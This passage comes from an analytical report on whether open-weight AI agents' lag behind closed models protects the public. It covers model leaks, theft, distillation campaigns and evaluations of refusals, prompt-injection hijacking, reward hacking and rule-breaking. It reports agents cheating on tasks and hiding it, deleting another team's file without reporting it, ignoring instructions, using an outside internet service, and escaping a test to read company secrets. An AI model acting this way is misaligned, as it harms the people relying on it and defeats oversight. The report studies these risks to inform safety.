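National rules face a similar difficulty. The United States can regulate Together AI, but Moonshot AI also sells Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service. A customer turned away by American hosts could go there or to a host in a third country. OpenRouter forbids using private networks to get around a provider's country restrictions, but admits that it can't always tell where a request comes from. Strict rules in one country would still inconvenience people who take the easiest option, as many careless users do, but they would be much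 less effective against someone who had lost an account and was looking for another.

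## Could leaked, stolen or distilled models remove the lag?

Providers and hosts can restrain users only while the strongest models stay with their developers. A leak would give everyone access to a closed model at once, while a thief might well keep a stolen model secret. Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, copies ability without the weights. There is more evidence for distillation than for leaks or theft, and it probably shortens the lag by a few months rather than removing it.

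| Route | Who ends up with the model | Cost of running it | Effect on the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | Anyone who finds a copy | The same as for an open-weight model of that size | Zero for the leaked model |
| Theft | The thief | The thief needs suitable servers | None for ordinary users, unless the thief publishes the weights |
| Distillation | The developer of the copy, and everyone else if it publishes the weights | Depends on the size of the copy, which can be much smaller than the original | Shorter |

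### Leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Hobbyists soon had the smallest version running on laptops. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept spreading. OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 in mid-March, so people with the leaked model were still well behind the frontier.

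The next well-known leak came in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called "Miqu" on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as a compressed copy of an old model that Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2. Both leaks apparently came from people with legitimate access to the weights, so the risk of a leak depends partly on how many outsiders hold a copy.

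If a frontier model leaked today, the lag would be zero for that model, but few people could run it at home. A model the size of Kimi K3 costs about $3,100 a weekend to run on rented chips. Reputable hosts would have legal reasons to refuse a leaked model, so users would have to set it up themselves or trust a less scrupulous company. Determined users would do so, but careless users mostly take the easiest option, and many would probably stay with the models they already had.

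Newer closed models would soon overtake the leaked one, which would restore the relative conclusion but not the absolute one.

### Theft and the security of weights

A government that stole a frontier model would probably keep the theft secret, because publishing the weights would reveal it and give the model to rivals. That government would no longer face a lag, but hobbyists would still have to wait as long as before. Criminals are less predictable. They could sell access, or threaten to publish the weights unless the developer paid, which could lead to a leak.

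A secret theft could still shorten the lag indirectly. The thief might pass the weights to a domestic developer, which could then train an open-weight model on the stolen model's answers. This would require no requests to the original provider, and outsiders would notice only an unusually good release.

In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, set out five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the strongest kind of attacker that its defences should usually stop.

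| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
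| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND thought that its top security level was out of reach in 2024 and would take years of work and government help to achieve. The security standard Anthropic put into effect in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or governments that specifically target Anthropic. This places it near RAND's third level.

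Such defences had mixed results in 2026. The criminals who tried to reach an unreleased Claude model failed, but the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July could read secrets stored on the company's network. Reading credentials falls far short of copying weights, but many thefts begin with stolen credentials.

A rival developer may not need the weights. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that distillation gets round defences against weight theft because the distiller uses the model much as a customer would.

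### How distillation works

Distillation is a standard technique that laboratories use on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 teaching the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. Using a competitor's model to build a rival one is disputed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all consider it a breach of their terms of service, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee, and OpenAI calls it adversarial distillation.

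Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how developers in China distill Claude even though Anthropic doesn't sell it there. They buy access from resellers that spread requests over large numbers of fraudulent accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

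The developer then sends huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a particular skill, such as coding or using tools. It can train its own model directly on the answers, use Claude to grade that model's outputs, or use Claude to write training tasks. The most valuable material is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which providers usually hide, showing only a summary. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek obtained such reasoning by asking Claude to reconstruct, step by step, how it had reached a finished answer.

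The amount of text is small by the standards of AI training. If the average exchange were 2,000 tokens long, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 would come to 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 460 times as many. Distilled text can't replace that general training. Developers mostly use it in post-training, a late stage where a small amount of good material can change a model's behaviour a lot.

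### The accusations of 2026

| Accuser | Accused | Alleged activity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges with Claude |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges from May to July, through 5,380 accounts |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days in July |
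| US agencies, September | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai | Billions of tokens since late 2024 |
| OpenAI, September | People working for Moonshot, among others | A campaign in July that grew to 15,000 suspicious users |

The September figures for Anthropic come from 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have matched its February total in just over four hours. Anthropic banned accounts in the meantime, but this evidently didn't stop DeepSeek.

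Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. If that is right, some people who thought they were using an open-weight model were using a closed frontier model, with Moonshot as an intermediary between them and Anthropic's monitoring, and the lag gave no protection in those cases.

In a White House memorandum on April 23, 2026, the presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that foreign organisations, most of them Chinese, were distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). He also warned that distillers could deliberately strip out safeguards, ASIS International reported. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that the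 government promised to share information with American developers, help them detect distillation and look for ways to hold offenders accountable. The day before the memorandum, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and allow sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the "core" of the six companies' development strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew about it. It alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

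The agencies include GPT-5 in their list of models they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and R1 had come out in January. DeepSeek may have distilled GPT-5 for a later model, but the mistake makes the list unreliable evidence of what went into R1.

OpenAI made its accusation on September 30. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes how the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and got the model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the operators neither broke the encryption nor got into stored conversations. OpenAI saw the first activity on July 1 and stopped the campaign on July 28. It attributed a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot but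 published no technical evidence for this.

### What the accused companies and China replied

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. The three companies had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*.

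Kratsios accused Moonshot of targeting Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, responded in July, pointing out that Fable had come out on July 1 and Kimi K3 on July 15. He joked that researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record. The Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻 quoted his remarks in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

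Anthropic had in fact released Claude Fable 5 in early June, which gave Moonshot about five weeks. That is far too short to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch, so Xia is right that K3 can't simply be a copy of Fable. But five weeks may be enough to train on Fable's answers during post-training. Xia's objection also doesn't apply to older Claude models, which Moonshot could have used for much longer.

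The Chinese government also rejected the accusations. In July it insisted that the country's AI sector had made its progress independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). In September the commerce ministry said that the American charges had no basis in fact or law (财新网, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练*, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some independent researchers were also sceptical, citing the lack of evidence and K3's own technical innovations.

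If Anthropic's figures are right, the volume of suspicious traffic is hard to dismiss. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's records, and no one can tell from heavy use of Claude alone how much the resulting data improved any model.

### Countermeasures

Providers have concentrated on hiding their models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 20, 2026) describes an experiment on how much this helps. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a stronger model's programming and defensive security work. One copy saw the summaries that customers can see, and the other saw the full reasoning. OpenAI then gave both a little reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and tested their hacking ability. The results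 below are from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

| Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores are for the largest reasoning allowance, about 520,000 tokens. With only 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench reversed, with the student trained on summaries scoring 18.0 per cent and the other 13.6. Training on full reasoning seems to help most on long problems, which are also where open-weight models lag furthest.

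OpenAI concludes that hiding a model's reasoning limits how much of its ability a distiller can copy, but the limit is loose. After reinforcement learning, the student model trained only on summaries of the reasoning still reached 73 per cent of the score of the student trained on the reasoning itself on ExploitBench, and 80 per cent on SEC-bench Pro.

OpenAI has made its models' reasoning much harder to extract. In its tests, six AI attackers recovered the reasoning behind an earlier answer in 54.0 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra's original defences, but in only 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra's. For reasoning about the question in progress, the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. At these rates, a million attempts on earlier answers would yield about 2,000 pieces of reasoning instead of 540,000. OpenAI also bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for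 coordinated distillation, so many of the accounts making those attempts would be banned before they finished.

Anthropic announced similar defences on October 12. It reported that they had cut the amount of reasoning extracted through its own service by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while blocking fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. OpenAI did not report how often its defences block legitimate requests. Its defences also make GPT-6.2 slower and more expensive for honest developers whose software edits earlier parts of a conversation, because the model discards the reasoning that followed the edited part and has to redo it.

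The three US agencies recommend that providers also subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. This could spoil a competitor's training run, but customers wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers without being told.

### How much of the catch-up does distillation explain?

Anthropic says that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The April memorandum says that distilled models don't match the original's full performance and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. If both claims were true, open-weight models would be further behind than their scores suggest, which would strengthen the argument that the lag acts as a buffer.

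*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) tested the second claim on ten private hacking scenarios, including an account takeover at a major American bank. The flaws were not public, so no developer could have trained its model on the answers. GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus both did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model GLM 5.1 had allegedly learned from. A small Qwen model, which can run on a laptop when compressed, also beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios.

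A distilled model can overtake its teacher by learning from several teachers and then practising by itself. Hacking suits this kind of practice because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Lebovic doesn't claim that the Chinese models were better overall. The ten scenarios cover a narrow set of skills, and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM 5.1. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that a distilled agent is always weaker than the original.

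Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best test so far of what happens when distillation gets harder. Chinese developers released no flagship model for about two months after K3, and some observers took this as a sign that tighter defences had stopped them from distilling other models. Then Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) called it the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models' capabilities come entirely from distillation. The commentary also repeats Moonshot's reply that K3's improvement came from its original architecture.

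*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 44 for K3. Its score on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 13 to 67 per cent, but it gained only two points on a difficult physics test. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, so Moonshot made these gains without building a new model from scratch.

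That pattern fits both explanations. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of targeting coding and tool use, but these are also the easiest skills to improve through practice on tasks that a computer can check. The timing doesn't settle the question either, because Moonshot could have kept whatever it collected from Claude between May and July and used it for K3.1 Pro. The reasoning that OpenAI's attackers extracted in late July came too late for K3 but early enough for its successor. The first Chinese flagship model trained mainly on data collected after October will be a better test.

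Comparing Amazon Ergo with Kimi K3.1 Pro gives a very rough estimate of how much distillation shortens the lag. If Amazon respected its competitors' terms, Ergo's lag of 175 days at release shows what a rich developer can do without forbidden distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Stopping distillation completely might therefore lengthen the lag from about two months to about six. If the frontier crossed the danger threshold in January 2027, open-weight models would then cross it in July instead of March. The two companies differ in many other ways, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

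Restricting access to a model slows distillation more reliably than filtering its answers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a copy's ability depends partly on how many outputs the distiller can collect and how much computing power it can train with. Once a model is on general sale, copying can start almost immediately. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

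## Are open-weight agents less safe as well as less capable?

The last premise of the lag argument is that weaker agents do less damage. This is probably true of the worst damage, which takes skill to cause. But harm also depends on how often an agent misbehaves, and on most tests open-weight models misbehave more often than the best closed ones. The difference depends heavily on the developer. In one December 2026 comparison, the two models that cheated most were both closed.

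### Chance times damage

The expected harm from a bad action is the chance that the agent takes it multiplied by the damage it does. Lower ability reduces the damage from actions that need skill, such as breaking into a network, but makes little difference to those that don't. Any agent can wipe a hard drive with a single command, and the amount lost depends on the permissions its owner granted.

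Lower ability may also raise the chance of a bad action. A weaker agent is more likely to misread an instruction, delete the wrong folder or obey a command an attacker has planted in a web page. In both cases below, which use invented figures, the weaker agent is five times as likely to do something bad.

| | Frontier agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of deleting the wrong files, per task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
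| Average damage per deletion | $500 | $500 |
| Expected damage from deletions, per task | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| Chance of attacking a stranger's system, per task | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Average damage per attack | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Expected damage from attacks, per task | $100 | $5 |

The weaker agent does five times as much expected damage as the frontier agent through deletions, but only a twentieth as much through attacks, because most of its attacks fail. Total expected damage is $100.50 per task for the frontier agent and $7.50 for the weaker one. The lag argument depends on the weaker agent's total being lower, as it is here.

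That result depends on a large difference in skill. An agent that misbehaves five times as often does less harm only if each bad action does less than a fifth of the damage. If open-weight models improved until their average attack did $2 million of damage, the expected damage would be $100 a task for both agents, although each attack by the frontier agent would still do five times as much damage. The lag therefore protects people less if less capable models also behave worse.

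Cheating could also do more harm as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports this warning from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which reasons that more capable models could find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect.

More capable models aren't necessarily safer either. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* finds that models trained to reason before answering are far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

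Testers measure several kinds of good behaviour separately. The most important here are refusing harmful requests, resisting hijacking by text the agent reads, staying within instructions, and not cheating on tasks. A model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Refusing harmful requests

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports the most detailed public tests of a recent open-weight model. CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no extra filters. It tested the American models with the filters their providers apply for the public. This is a fair comparison for someone who runs GLM-5.2 themselves, but a host that added its own filters could get better results.

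CAISI first made 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed, so an attacker gained little from them.

The result was very different when nobody mentioned a malicious purpose. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. The model could take up to 300 turns on each task, and it never refused.

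This helps explain an apparent disagreement with the nonprofit SaferAI. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. The hacking result matches what CAISI found on the Chrome tasks. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend much more on whether the user states a bad intention than on the task itself.

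CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models but many more than the American ones. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concludes that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", because a model's safeguards matter as much as its ability.

CAISI's results for DeepSeek in September 2025 were worse. GovConExec reports that when CAISI used jailbreaks, DeepSeek's models answered 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* lists the American models as GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss. Because gpt-oss is also open-weight, the study compared American models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open ones.

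Refusals can also be easy to bypass. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found this in Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though the model complied with only 0.3 per cent of direct requests for help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack.

Fewer refusals can sometimes benefit the public. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Claude Opus 4.7, which refuses hacking tasks far more firmly, might have been much less helpful.

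Refusals do little to restrain careless users, who, like the man who wanted a gym class, rarely ask for anything harmful. GLM-5.2's answers to openly criminal requests are reassuring, but it will build a working attack when nobody has mentioned a crime, and this is the more important finding for careless users.

### Resisting hijacking

The damage from prompt injection, which CAISI calls "agent hijacking", depends mainly on what the attacker wants and what the agent can access. A weak agent can forward its owner's passwords as easily as a strong one, so lower ability offers little protection.

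To test GLM-5.2, CAISI created a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It hid attacks in this material and checked whether the agent carried out any part of the attacker's task. There were four such tasks and three hiding places. For each combination of model, task and hiding place, CAISI used whichever of 31 public attacks had worked best in earlier trials. None of the attacks it used hijacked GLM-5.2.

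CAISI then used an automated system that keeps generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. This test is weaker evidence than the first because it covered only one attacker task and one place to hide the attack. However, a serious attacker would be more likely to write a new attack, as this system does, than to reuse a published one.

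GLM-5.2 looks much better than the DeepSeek models of a year earlier. In 2025 CAISI found that agents running DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the test environment, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or passed on login details. The two assessments covered models from different developers, so they don't show that open-weight models in general have improved.

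Later results from the security company Gray Swan suggest that they remain uneven. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives each model's chance of being hijacked at least once in 15 different attacks. The chance was 94.3 per cent for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, both open-weight. Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3 and 2.5 per cent, and the Claude models were close behind.

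Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on general ability in December, so its developer's progress on ability evidently hadn't brought comparable security.

An agent that runs all day may face far more than 15 attacks. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, Gray Swan's figures would imply a success rate of about 6.7 per cent per attack for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 0.16 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. Over 100 attacks, the chance of at least one success would be 99.9 per cent for Kimi and 14 per cent for Gemini. Real attacks are not independent, because an attack that fails once will often fail again, but the calculation shows why even a well-defended agent is risky if its owner gives it every password and lets it read anything.

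### Staying within instructions

An agent can break its instructions without anyone attacking it. The security company Irregular examined this in GLM-5.3, and Pogorelec (2026) describes the results in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

Irregular first asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had deliberately added to open-source code. The model had memorized much of the original code during training, which made the additions easier to spot. Memorized code contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model broke no rule by using it, and Irregular had seen closed models do the same.

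In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced memorized code word for word anyway and used it to reach the right answers, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the violation.

The rule was minor and breaking it hurt nobody, but it resembles instructions that owners give their agents, such as "don't touch the shared folder", where ignoring the rule makes the job easier. The article gives no violation rate and no closed-model results for the same rule, so the test shows that GLM-5.3 breaks instructions but not that it does so more often than closed models do.

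The same agent also had offensive skill. Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 simulated attacks, each requiring several dependent steps. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy, but incautious users skip this step.

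An agent might also fail to do what its owner wants because it is incompetent. On a private CAISI test, models had to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2's versions passed 41.7 per cent of the hidden checks, compared with 60.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.0 per cent for GPT-5.5. This supports the idea that weaker agents make more mistakes on the same work, though the test measured whether the programs worked, not whether agents did damage such as deleting a folder.

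Evidence from everyday use is plentiful but hard to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported on public sites. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them, or 17.2 per cent, as destructive actions, and rated 121 as severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible. Nobody has verified the reports. They show that agents often go beyond what people want, but because the totals combine all models, we can't tell whether open-weight agents do it more.

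### Cheating on tasks

Cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, means getting credit for a task without properly doing it. An agent might tamper with the program that grades its work, or reach the goal in a way that defeats the task's purpose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done. This resembles the careless deletions that users complain about, so Gray Swan's rates are some evidence about accidents as well as dishonesty.

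| Model | Weights | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

The four open-weight entries include models from NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot. Even the best of them cheated about 21 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra and four times as often as Claude Fable 5.2. To be safer than Astra, it would have to do less than about a 21st as much damage each time it cheated. That may be the case when cheating involves hacking, but probably not when it involves deleting a file.

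The open-weight models look ordinary or even good compared with other closed models. The best open-weight model cheated less often than the worst of the Gemini 4 models, and all four cheated less often than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in more than half of their runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash is one of Google's cheaper models, so someone who chooses a closed model to save money could get an agent that cheats more often than any of the open-weight ones.

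Small differences in the table mean little, since Claude Opus 5.5's true rate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for its public tests itself and publishes the data.

Other tests confirm that cheating is common among closed models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested on hacking tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

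AISI used an AI monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions, and treats its figures as minimum estimates because the monitor probably missed some cases. In one test, a set-up mistake made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code using an outside service on the open internet. A careless owner who gives an agent an impossible task and leaves it running overnight creates much the same situation, but with no institute monitoring the agent.

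Clear instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, all but one model cheated. Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and in the strictest version listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more after a warning than before.

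A careful user can therefore reduce cheating considerably by writing better instructions, whichever model they run. An incautious user probably won't write them, so their agent will cheat at a rate closer to the 33 per cent.

### Safeguards that survive modification

AISI notes that refusal training is often easy to reverse. CAISI tested only GLM-5.2's original weights, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

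Researchers have tried to build safeguards that are harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to withstand simulated attempts to strip out its safeguards. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of further training. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Qi and colleagues, found that small changes to the attack could defeat defences of this kind, and that the original tests had overstated their durability.

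Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better, because people can't easily get a model to produce what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data with text relevant to biological weapons removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, and the filtering caused no visible loss of other abilities. Moonshot has since filtered hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

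Filtering dangerous information out of training data suits agents less well than chatbots. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use such information if somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool, and most agents can search the web. Filtering also works best for specialised knowledge, but agents can do harm with ordinary knowledge that they need to be useful, such as how to delete a file.

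An alternative is to add safeguards outside the model. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A host could run it on every request, but a person who runs their own model would have to install it and could switch it off whenever it blocked a request they wanted to make.

### What the incautious user gets by default

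Removable safeguards are mainly a problem with malicious users. Somebody who wants an agent to sort their email has no reason to remove them and will usually run the model unmodified. For this person, the model's default behaviour matters more than how well its safeguards survive an attack on the weights. Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, makes a similar point about companies that host open-weight models for their own staff. He says these companies need to know that reasonable behaviour is built in.

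A careless user could still get a modified model by accident. Many people download compressed copies made by strangers, who may have made other changes to the model as well. Tests of the official weights would not reveal those changes.

The tests also tend to cover the wrong models for judging the typical unsupervised agent. CAISI and Irregular tested full-sized GLM models, but OpenClaw's users make much more use of the smaller GLM 5.3 Flash. If the smaller model is easier to hijack or worse at following rules, as OpenClaw's advice about weaker models suggests, these results make the typical unsupervised agent look safer than it is.

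## Can many cheap agents do the work of one frontier agent?

Many cheap agents can match a frontier agent on some tasks. Repeated attempts can turn a small chance of success into a large one, and some open-weight models can make dozens of attempts for the price of one closed-model run. This works only if the weaker agent has some chance of completing every step, somebody can tell when an attempt has succeeded, and failed attempts don't alert anyone. One careless user rarely meets these conditions. But a large population of careless users makes a huge number of attempts without anyone planning it, so even very rare accidents will happen to somebody.

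### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an agent has a chance p of completing a task on each try. It fails a given try with probability 1 − p, and if the tries are independent, it fails all k tries with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The chance that at least one try succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

The chance p that a single try succeeds falls as tasks get longer. An attack on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network takes 32 steps. If one mistake anywhere ruins the run, an agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time finishes 52 per cent of its runs (0.98<sup>32</sup>). An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes only 3.4 per cent, and needs about 22 tries to match the stronger agent's chance of success in one try.

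Whether those extra tries are worth buying depends on their price. The table applies the UK AI Security Institute's prices for a full run with two open-weight models ($46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, against $85 for Claude Opus) to agents of different reliability. The reliability figures are invented, because the institute did not estimate any model's success rate per step.

| Reliability per step | Runs finished | Tries needed to match one run at 98% | Cost at $46 a run | Cost at $1.19 a run |
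|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 4 | $184 | $5 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 22 | $1,012 | $26 |
| 80% | 0.08% | 937 | $43,000 | $1,100 |
| 70% | 0.001% | 67,000 | $3.1 million | $80,000 |

A low price can make up for a moderate difference in ability but not a large one. At GLM-5.2's price, even the agent that is 95 per cent reliable per step costs twice as much as one $85 run. At V4-Pro's price, repeated tries cost less than that run down to about 87 per cent reliability per step, but quickly become far more expensive below that.

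Assuming that any mistake is fatal may make the weaker agent look worse than it is. If an agent can notice a failed step and repeat it, the 90 per cent agent needs about 36 step attempts on average to finish all 32 steps, and the 98 per cent agent about 33. Different agents can also build on each other's work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that used the progress an earlier, different model had made in a target system, which saved time and money.

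Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but the best open-weight model tested, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 steps in more than half of its runs. When the researchers planted errors in a model's earlier answers, its later accuracy fell further. A fresh copy starts without earlier errors, which is one reason to prefer several short attempts to one long one. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models that reason before answering.

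### Repeated sampling in practice

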